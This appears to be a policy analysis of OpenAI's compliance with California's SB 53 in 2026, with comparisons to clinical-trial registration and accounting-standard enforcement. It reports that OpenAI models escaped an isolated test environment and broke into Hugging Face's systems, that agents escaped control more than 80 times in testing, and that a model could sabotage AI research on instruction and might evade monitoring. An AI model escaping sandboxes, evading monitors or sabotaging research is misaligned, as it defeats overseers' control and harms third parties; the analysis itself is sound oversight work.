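OpenAI wrote a safety policy long before California required one. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025. On 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach and said the new document applied relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

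| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
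| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, but none for manipulation |
| Action at the middle level | High: tighter security and safeguards against misuse, plus safeguards against misbehaviour by some models used inside OpenAI | Tier 2: nothing specific |
| Action at the top level | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: nothing specific |

The cyber levels in the two frameworks are nearly identical. Tier 2 repeats most of the definition of High, and Tier 3 closely follows Critical. But the legal framework requires no particular action at any tier. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and promises not to deploy a model if it judges the remaining risk to be above acceptable levels. If a model in development reached the top cyber level, the Preparedness Framework would require OpenAI to stop, while the legal framework would let it continue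 if it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

In Europe, the Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of a longer document that OpenAI prepared under the EU's Code of Practice. The Code requires companies to state the safeguards for each tier, so the AI Office may have specific commitments that the public can't see. In California, the summary is the whole framework, so the attorney general can't use SB 53 to enforce a promise that appears only in the longer document.

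The Preparedness Framework also has loopholes. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the text requires and which it only allows or encourages, and reached the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. For example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

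### Which document was binding before May?

SB 53 required OpenAI to have a published framework from 1 January, but the company doesn't appear to have publicly named one as its legal framework until 28 May. In February, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the legally binding framework, as did *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI defended its conduct under that document and, in the replies Nolan reports, didn't dispute that it was binding.

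That is suggestive, but OpenAI had little to gain from such an argument. Without the Preparedness Framework, it might have had no published framework for those months, which would have been a clearer violation than the one the Midas Project alleged. The Preparedness Framework was most likely binding by default until May. If so, the attorney general could in April have enforced OpenAI's promise to halt development, but probably could not have done so in June.

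A court might decide that OpenAI made parts of its older Preparedness Framework binding again. OpenAI wrote that the two frameworks together describe its practices, and the new one refers readers to the old one for details of who makes decisions.

### February: did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

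The Midas Project alleged that this rating triggered a duty that OpenAI hadn't met. It argued that a High cyber rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The worry was that a model with strong hacking skills, used inside OpenAI, might get around the company's own controls.

OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

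In a note in the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it could give the impression that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, predates the dispute. It lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but adds "probably". An informed reader had therefore understood the text much as the Midas Project later did, without being certain.

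Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks, and OpenAI used the disputed model's system card to explain what it had meant. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have clarified the framework's rule before releasing the model. That is a fair criticism even if OpenAI's account of its intentions is true.

The claim about autonomy is hard to check. OpenAI acknowledges that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. According to the same system card, testers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Experts were directing the work, so this doesn't prove long-range autonomy, but it is a reason to be less confident in the claim than OpenAI is.

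OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of ability, but concluded that the extra safeguards didn't apply because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it might have had to apply the safeguards.

If the safeguards were required, OpenAI probably fell short. It was monitoring internal use of the model, but not in real time, and it wrote that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on internal-use safeguards. OpenAI had some reassuring evidence. Its monitoring suggested that the model had a low tendency towards misalignment, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low rates of covert deception. But Apollo also found that the model scored almost perfectly on short tasks where it was told to sabotage AI research. Apollo warned that such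 results may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding has followed.

### September: the missing tiers

The second dispute concerns what OpenAI left out of its reports. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a Midas Project analysis alleging that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026. After publishing its legal framework, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a risk tier for any of them. The Midas Project also alleges that OpenAI failed to publish an assessment of loss of control, one of the framework's four risks.

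OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told Forlini that it invests heavily in evaluating new risks and shares its findings in system cards and frameworks. It also repeated that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. OpenAI had assessed all these models under that framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

The allegation is weak for harmful manipulation, because the legal framework has no tiers for that risk and OpenAI wrote that it was still working out how to assess it. It is only a little stronger for cyber attacks, because Critical and Tier 3 have nearly the same definition, so a reader who knows that Astra is Critical can work out its tier. OpenAI also promised to publish "details of these assessments" and to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but never expressly promised to publish a tier for every model.

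The complaint is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe this risk is. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it makes under its framework. So if OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary, and if it didn't assess Astra for this risk, it appears to have departed from its framework.

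OpenAI's best defence may be that it published the substance under other headings. It assesses its models for self-improvement, which the legal framework includes under loss of control. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI also reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. But the loss-of-control tiers depend partly on whether a model *can* reliably evade monitoring, and a model could be better than its predecessor at hiding misbehaviour even if it misbehaves less often.

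The framework does not commit OpenAI to different safeguards for each tier, although Forlini writes that OpenAI made such a commitment. Publishing "Tier 3" would therefore have shown how OpenAI classified Astra without obliging the company to do anything more. The possible fine is also small, at most $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation.

### The Hugging Face incident and the reporting duty

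In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and says it learned about it from Hugging Face.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in to the state, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The reason is the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a frontier model counts only if it causes "death or bodily injury", and damage counts only if it is catastrophic. Nobody has reported either kind of harm from the break-in.

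The provision on models that deceive their developer comes closer to covering the incident, but it excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. That exclusion might not apply here, because the models were taking a test of hacking skill, which isn't obviously designed to make them deceive OpenAI. But it's unclear whether they deceived OpenAI or simply went unnoticed. A company that decides for itself whether to report has an obvious reason to resolve such doubts in favour of not reporting.

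The public probably learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure than it would have from a compulsory report, because California keeps individual incident reports confidential. The disclosure may also have encouraged Anthropic and Meta, which, according to The Next Web, revealed similar breakouts within days. But each company chose which incidents to reveal and how much to say about them.

The incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI had to halt development. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several critics who thought the models had reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that they had on a plain reading of the Preparedness Framework. But he pointed out that its definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws in this case might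 not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly but promised a technical report. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and thought the unreleased Astra might be Critical (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

Even if the July models were Critical, California probably could not have enforced a halt under SB 53, because OpenAI had left its promise to halt out of its legal framework two months earlier.

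Johnston also saw the models' days of independent operation as support for the position his group took in February. Those days make it hard for OpenAI to argue that its newer models lack long-range autonomy, but they are weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

### Why the attorney general used older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business practices and make the company give up any profits from practices he considers risky.

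The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws but not SB 53. One is the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, something that harms or endangers the community at large.

SB 53 would have been a poor basis for this case. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI and focuses on transparency and risk management. The law lets the attorney general seek fines but doesn't provide for court orders changing how a company tests its models. A case based on its reporting duty would also have had to show that the event met the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

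The older laws fit the allegations better. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, when it knew the models were dangerous and the environment flawed. He also alleges that in the weeks before the break-in, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If a court agrees that the public statements were misleading, it won't matter whether OpenAI made them in a legal framework or a blog post. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, because it concerns the danger to the public.

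OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since July and strengthened its safeguards. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the office. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

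SB 53 could still become part of the suit. Under the unfair competition law, a business practice can be "unlawful" because it breaks another statute, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. That is close to what SB 53 prohibits, although SB 53 applies to a company's published framework and not to every internal policy. By early December, less than three weeks after Bonta filed the suit, there was no sign that he had added an SB 53 claim.

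### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

The Next Web reports that in August, between the incident and the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once fought.

OpenAI may have learned from the incident. It was one of the most serious failures yet at an AI company, and OpenAI disclosed it even though the state's reporting rules did not cover it. A broader duty would place little extra burden on OpenAI if it planned to disclose such incidents anyway, and would also apply to companies that might otherwise not disclose them.

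A less generous reading is that stricter rules would hinder competitors. Suppose compliance costs every large developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 4% for one that earns $500 million and has just become subject to the heavier duties. The larger company might gain from the rule even if it found compliance burdensome.

OpenAI's position on federal law counts against the crudest version of this reading. OpenAI wants frontier safety requirements to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to startups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. This would protect the smallest companies, but not a mid-sized rival that was catching up. While asking for a stronger law in one state, OpenAI also resisted compulsory outside testing in Massachusetts, which suggests that any change of heart has limits. Its motives may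 well be mixed, but a wider reporting duty would give California useful information whichever reading is right.

### The incentive to promise less

Under SB 53, precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, and the risk grows over time. Suppose a company promises to retest its models every month for two years and has a 5% chance of missing any given test. If the misses are independent, the company has about a 71% chance of missing at least one test (1 − 0.95^24).

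*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, describes two cases that show the difference. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Anyone could see the conflict because the promise contained a number.

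Google, by contrast, had promised new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its existing evaluations applied, then added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. The increase looks material, but Google never said how large an increase had to be to count, so it would be much harder to prove that it had broken its promise.

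OpenAI's two frameworks fit the same pattern. The promise to halt development appears in the document OpenAI calls its own approach but not in the one it wrote for regulators, although both have similar cyber tiers. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework, which Gallagher calls significantly thinner. A company trying to avoid liability would arrange its documents in much the same way, but neither case proves that motive.

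Fines alone can't explain much of this caution. On average, the company in the retesting example would miss 1.2 tests in two years and pay at most $1.2 million in fines. Keeping a promise to halt development could cost far more.

That pressure can also affect how a company measures its models. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. OpenAI would have faced the same pressure in February, when a finding of long-range autonomy would have triggered safeguards that the company apparently didn't have ready.

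Gallagher concludes that when companies write their own rules, they will converge on the weakest ones. This is plausible for the legal documents but too strong in general, because customers, staff and rivals still give companies reasons to promise more. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, considers it arguably a strength that SB 53 leaves the details open. But a law could let companies choose their own thresholds and still require them to name a specific action for each. It could also require a company to resolve any ambiguity in its framework before releasing the model concerned, which would have prevented much of the February dispute.

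Bonta's lawsuit may change these incentives. If a company can face an unfair competition claim over misleading statements in any public document, it gains less protection by leaving its detailed promises out of its legal framework. Companies might take more care to keep those promises. They might also make fewer of them, and the public would lose some of the voluntary disclosure that revealed the Hugging Face incident.

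## Two older industries where voluntary formats became law: clinical trials and company accounts

California's law is less than a year old and covers only a handful of companies, so nobody can measure its effect precisely. Clinical trials and company accounts offer much more evidence, with years of data and thousands of cases. In both fields, some organisations used a common format before any general law required it, and governments later made it compulsory, so researchers have been able to study what changed.

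### The journals' rule of 2004

A clinical trial tests a treatment on human volunteers. If a drug company runs five trials and publishes only the two that went well, doctors will think the drug is better than it is. Registration makes this selective publication harder. Before a trial starts, its sponsor, usually a company or university, posts a public entry saying what it will test, on whom, and which result it will treat as the main one. Anyone can then see if the results are never published.

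The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and federal law already required sponsors to register some trials of treatments for serious diseases. But *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) points out that sponsors did not fully comply with such laws. It also describes a scandal that drew attention to the problem in 2004, when GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over the suppression of trial results showing that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children.

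In September of that year, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its members would not publish a trial unless the sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first participant. The committee was a small group that included the editors of several leading journals. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. The register had to be free to search and run by a non-profit body. Only ClinicalTrials.gov then qualified, according to *The ICMJE and URM*, an article on the committee's work. The committee asked for a minimal set of information and later adopted a World Health Organization list of 20 fields.

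Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, found that the number of trials registered there rose by 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May 2005 to 22,714 on 11 October. No new federal duty began that summer, so the journals' deadline is the most likely cause. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the current guideline on reporting randomised trials, also credits the journals' policy with a substantial increase in registration. Part of the increase was probably a one-off, as sponsors registered trials they had started earlier.

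The entries were numerous, but many were incomplete. Zarin and colleagues found that companies had left the field for the main outcome blank in 24% of the 2,670 studies they registered between the two dates. A sponsor that doesn't name its main outcome in advance can pick a flattering one later, and preventing this is a major purpose of registration. However, the share of industry trials with vague names for the treatment, a habit of four drug companies, fell from 10% to 2%.

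The rule also worked much better at journals that enforced it. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* examined reports of randomised trials in leading clinical journals in November 2010. Journals on the committee gave a registration number in 38 of 39 reports (97%). Journals that said they followed the committee's recommendations gave one in 95 of 190 (50%), only slightly more than the 45% at journals that didn't endorse them, so endorsement evidently achieved little unless editors checked for the number. Committee journals are among the most prestigious and probably attract better-run trials, which may explain some of their higher rate.

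### A law with few penalties

In 2007, Congress made it compulsory to register clinical trials and report their results. The law covers most trials of drugs and devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, except those in the earliest stages of testing. Sponsors normally have a year after completing a trial to post its results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not they also publish an article.

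Enforcement took much longer. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* explains that the FDA could not enforce the duty until a detailed rule in 2016 allowed for fines. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, the law effectively came into force only for trials due after January 2018. The institute built the tracker because the FDA wasn't publishing compliance figures itself.

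Three of the institute's researchers, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, published the main study of the law's early record in *The Lancet* in 2020. They followed 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of them (41%) on time and for 2,686 (64%) either on time or late. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. Companies complied more often than universities, and sponsors with many trials complied far more often than those with few.

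Newer figures are only slightly better. FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. In Europe, a law that took effect in 2022 also gives sponsors a year to publish results. Till Bruckner, founder of the campaign group TranspariMED, led a study of the first 234 trials whose results were due under it and describes the study in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*.

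| Trials | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|
| US law, trials due by September 2019 | 41% | 64% |
| US law, FDA's analysis in 2026 | Not given | About 70% |
| EU law, first 234 trials due | 50% | 58% |

The two American figures come from different methods, so the rise from 64% to 70% may not be a real improvement.

The FDA has rarely used its powers. It can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, then up to $10,000 a day if the sponsor doesn't correct them within 30 days (Center for Biosimilars). It sent its first formal notice, to Acceleron Pharma, in April 2021, almost 14 years after Congress passed the law. It had warned Acceleron nine months earlier (CenterWatch, *FDA Issues First-Ever Rebuke to Sponsor for Failing to Submit ClinicalTrials.gov Info*). By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices (Wicks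 and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*). The agency's own list shows no fine for any of the eight (FDA, *ClinicalTrials.gov*). In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

A rough calculation shows that sponsors had little to fear. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack the required results. Eight notices for 3,000 trials is about one in 375. Even if each notice had brought a $10,000 fine, the average cost would have been about $27 per trial. Daily fines could raise that much higher, but only if the FDA started imposing them.

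The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA for more notices, more fines and a public list of warnings. FDA (2024) granted the petition in part. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its warnings but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion.

Fines might also fail to address many of the causes. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, but Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers in the field, think most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or sponsors that no longer exist. Lawyers who advise sponsors have some reason to take this view, but it fits the finding that large sponsors, which can afford compliance staff, did much better than small ones. Reminders should help when sponsors forget, but they won't stop a company from hiding results.

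### Did the weak law do anything?

A 41% rate of on-time reporting is poor, but it might have been lower without the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about 90% of the universities' completed trials that were more than 13 months old had no results on the American register. The researchers counted only four of those 1,468 trials as covered by the American law. Among the covered trials that DeVito and colleagues studied, 36% had no results. The comparison is crude, because British universities may have published results elsewhere, and a court ruling that February had extended the American law to older trials. But the difference is so large that the legal duty probably had some effect even without fines.

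More specific duties have a better record. When the FDA approves a drug, it sometimes requires the company to do further studies, or the company agrees to do them. Companies completed these studies for nearly nine out of ten drugs that had them, and published the large majority of the results, according to RAPS's *Study* (2026). The FDA knows which company must do each study, and the company is selling a drug that the FDA regulates. Under the 2007 law, by contrast, the agency has to work out which of thousands of trials are covered and who is responsible for each.

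Under Europe's newer law, some sponsors have clearly complied in form only. Bruckner's team found 47 documents, posted as results, that lacked the number of participants, data on at least one main outcome, or both. In some cases the team couldn't tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Sponsors could upload a PDF with almost anything in it, apparently because no regulator checked. The American register requires a fixed format, and the National Library of Medicine reviews each submission. TranspariMED notes that American submissions often need several rounds of review before they meet basic standards, so without review, many sponsors would probably post inadequate results.

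European regulators have responded mainly with more monitoring. The European Medicines Regulatory Network promised to publish quarterly counts of trials with results by the end of 2026 and said that member states were considering further national measures. Goldacre (2015) had already argued in *How to Get All Trials Reported* for routine audits and for holding named individuals accountable.

### Why a rejection could work faster than a fine

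A journal editor can enforce the registration rule in about a minute by checking that a submitted article has a registration number with an early enough date. The FDA has to enforce the reporting rule on people who aren't asking it for anything at the time. It must find a missing report, decide whether the law covers the trial, identify who is responsible, send a warning, wait, and then send a formal notice.

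The journals also controlled access to publication, which scientists need for their careers. Companies use articles in respected journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs. A trial can't be registered on time once its first participant has enrolled, so a researcher who might want to publish in a leading journal has to register at the start. By contrast, a sponsor that misses the FDA's deadline for posting results can still post them after a warning and will probably pay nothing.

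*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* offers some support for this explanation. It followed 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Researchers published articles on 69% of them but posted results on a register for only 46%. The gap doesn't measure noncompliance, because researchers may have had no legal duty to post results for many of these trials, but it does suggest that they cared more about publishing articles.

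This comparison between a private rule and a law is unfair, though. The journals required an entry of about 20 fields, while the law also required detailed results, which take far more work and may be embarrassing. The journals also lack power where the public most needs it, because a company that wants to hide a bad trial has no article for an editor to refuse. Only a law, or another body the company depends on, can force it to disclose those results.

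### Accounting standards before and after 2005

International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) are a common set of rules for company accounts, covering matters such as when to count a sale as income. Some countries, including Germany, let companies use them in place of national rules, and some companies did so voluntarily. In 2002 the EU made them compulsory for the group accounts of most listed companies, from financial years beginning in 2005.

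Economists first looked for the effects in share trading. A share is liquid if investors can buy and sell it cheaply. One measure of liquidity is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell a share, divided by their midpoint. If she can buy at €100.50 and sell at €99.50, the spread is 1%. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that an investor knows more about the company than they do, so better accounts should narrow it.

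*Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (2008) studied 26 countries and found that liquidity rose on average around the time the standards became compulsory. Other changes around that time may also have contributed. A timeline by Leuz (2015) shows that new EU rules on insider trading, company disclosures, takeovers and investment services came in between 2004 and 2008. The EU had also told its members to enforce the standards, and some set up new bodies to do so.

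### How the researchers separated the mandate from enforcement

*Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) examines which of these changes raised liquidity. It considers four explanations: the new standards raised it by themselves; the standards raised it, but only in countries with strong legal systems; tighter enforcement raised it, alone or together with the standards; or the cause was unrelated to accounts, such as the insider trading rules.

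They collected 613,752 quarterly observations of companies in 56 countries from 2001 to 2009. They also surveyed regulators and accountants at PricewaterhouseCoopers to find out when each country had substantially tightened its enforcement of accounting rules. Their basic model was:

liquidity measure = *a* + *b* × IFRS + company characteristics + fixed effects

IFRS is 0 before a company's first compulsory accounts under the standards and 1 afterwards. The company characteristics include size and how much its share price moves. The fixed effects remove differences between countries and industries, along with anything that affected a whole group of countries in a given quarter, such as a financial crisis. The coefficient *b* is the remaining change associated with the standards. The liquidity measure is in logarithms and rises as trading gets more expensive, so a *b* of −0.195 means trading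 frictions fell by about 18% (e^−0.195 − 1 ≈ −0.18).

The researchers then tested the explanations in turn.

1. **They split up the countries.** Across all countries, the mandate had no significant effect on liquidity. There was an effect in the EU, but it came entirely from five countries that had tightened enforcement at about the same time: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and Norway, which isn't an EU member but follows its financial rules. Liquidity there improved by 18% to 23%.
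2. **They checked for unrelated causes.** They added the other EU directives to the model, and the result hardly changed. They also compared companies within the same country. A company whose financial year ended in December published its first compulsory accounts in early 2006, while one with a June year-end did so about six months later. A new insider trading law would have affected both at once, so it couldn't explain a difference in timing between them.
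3. **They checked for strong legal systems.** If good institutions were enough, well-governed countries that adopted the standards without changing enforcement should also have benefited. In most versions of the test they didn't. Australia, for example, saw no significant gain.
4. **They looked at companies that had already switched.** These voluntary adopters had little or nothing to change when the standards became compulsory, but stricter enforcement still applied to them. Their liquidity improved in the five countries and not elsewhere.
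5. **They found countries where the two changes came at different times.** Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey adopted the standards first and tightened enforcement one to three years or so later. Japan tightened enforcement in 2005 without adopting the standards at all.

| Group | New standards at that time? | Tighter enforcement at that time? | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five European countries | Yes | Yes | 18–23% better |
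| Rest of the EU | Yes | No | No clear change |
| Adopting countries outside the EU | Yes | No | No clear change |
| Earlier voluntary adopters in the five countries | No | Yes | Better, by a similar amount in most tests |
| Countries that tightened enforcement separately | No | Yes | About 16% better |
| Japan | No | Yes | About 15% better |

Liquidity improved in every group with tighter enforcement, with or without new standards, but didn't clearly improve in any group that got only the standards. Christensen and colleagues concluded that the standards were unlikely to be an important cause of the gains.

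Enforcement mostly meant reading accounts and publishing the mistakes. Germany set up a panel in July 2005 that examined about 130 companies, or 15% of those listed, in each of its first two years. It found and disclosed errors in roughly a third of cases, and share prices reacted. The UK's review panel, which had previously waited for complaints, began selecting accounts itself, partly at random, and gained more money and wider powers. The Dutch regulator started reviewing accounts before it had the legal authority to do so. A German company in 2006 therefore had a real chance of having its accounts checked that year, whereas most sponsors of overdue clinical trials faced little chance of any check.

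### Replies and remaining doubts

Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, disagreed with this conclusion, arguing that the evidence, taken at face value, suggests that both enforcement and the standards matter. In the test that produced the 16% figure, the gain in the five countries was 24%, and the extra eight percentage points could come from the standards. But the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Companies new to the standards also didn't gain clearly more than the earlier voluntary adopters, as they should have if the standards had added much.

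Christensen and colleagues caution that countries chose when to tighten enforcement, and those that did may have made other improvements at the same time, as Germany did when it also tightened its regulation of auditors in 2005. The researchers had to judge which changes counted as substantial, and they didn't measure the costs of the reforms or any benefit other than liquidity. The standards may also have made enforcement easier in Europe, although Japan shows that they weren't essential.

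Researchers were still studying the question more than a decade later. Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024), in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, note that the 2013 results could be due to enforcement, unobserved factors or the standards themselves. They investigate whether the companies with the least liquid shares, which had the most to gain from clearer accounts, benefited more than others. The average effect across all companies could be zero even if that group gained.

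### Serious adopters and label adopters

*Adopting a Label* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2013) found large differences between companies using the same standards, IFRS. Companies have a lot of freedom in how they apply accounting rules, so one might adopt the standards as part of a wider effort to be open with investors, while another might change as little as possible and simply announce that its accounts now follow IFRS.

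Daske and colleagues sorted companies into "serious" and "label" adopters based on whether, around the switch, they had gained stronger reasons to be open, reported more informative figures, and drawn more attention from outsiders such as analysts. On average, companies that adopted the standards voluntarily often saw no change in liquidity or in the return that investors demanded. But the researchers found that serious adopters became more liquid and could raise money more cheaply, while label adopters saw no such benefit. They found similar results for companies that the law had forced to switch.

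These results don't prove that the standards helped the serious adopters, because a company that has decided to be more open would probably have impressed investors under its old national rules too. But investors could apparently tell the two groups apart, although both used the same label. Readers of AI safety frameworks have to make a similar distinction when two developers comply with SB 53 but only one has made promises specific enough to test.

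### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most obvious problem is the small number of developers. In the study by DeVito and colleagues, one more trial reported on time would have raised the rate by about 0.02 percentage points. Among the seven developers compared before and after California's law, one company changes the rate by 14 percentage points, so a single merger, change of chief executive or scandal could look like the effect of a law.

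AI also has no comparison cases like Sweden or Japan. The accounting researchers could separate the effects of two changes because countries adopted them at different times and most companies reported under one country's rules. The same few AI developers are subject to both California's law and the EU's AI Act, which leaves almost no unregulated developers to compare them with.

Measurement is also harder for AI. Anyone with trading data can calculate a spread for every day since the 1990s, and it means the same thing throughout. A clinical trial's main outcome doesn't become obsolete while the trial is running. AI tests can become useless within a few years, as MMLU did, so a researcher comparing reports from 2024 and 2027 would be looking at different tests of different abilities. There is also no agreed measure of whether better reports have made models safer, and the disasters these laws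 are meant to prevent are too rare for counts of them to serve as one.

Finally, AI developers can publish their reports without an outside institution's approval. A trial sponsor needs an editor to accept its article, and a listed company needs an auditor to sign its accounts, but OpenAI can put a system card on its own website whenever it likes. Illinois's audits and the federal proposals for licensed verifiers would create something like an auditor, but accounting had an established profession, with its own training and rules, long before 2005. Large customers or cloud companies could act more like journals by refusing any model without a complete report. There is little sign that they do, and a developer with enough other customers could ignore them.

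Enforcement is easier in AI because there are fewer companies to oversee. The German panel could examine only 15% of listed companies a year, and the FDA has thousands of overdue trials to follow up. A regulator responsible for about a dozen frontier developers could read all of their reports. But checking whether a report is right would still take far more skill than looking for a registration number, and the AI Office has few people to do it.

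The accounting study also suggests a better test of the effect of that enforcement. Developers that already published safety documents resemble the companies that adopted IFRS early. If enforcement matters in itself, their documents should also improve after August 2026, even though their formats don't have to change. The first evidence from the EU's training-data summaries is mixed. OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra more punctually than an earlier one, but the new summary got no better grades.
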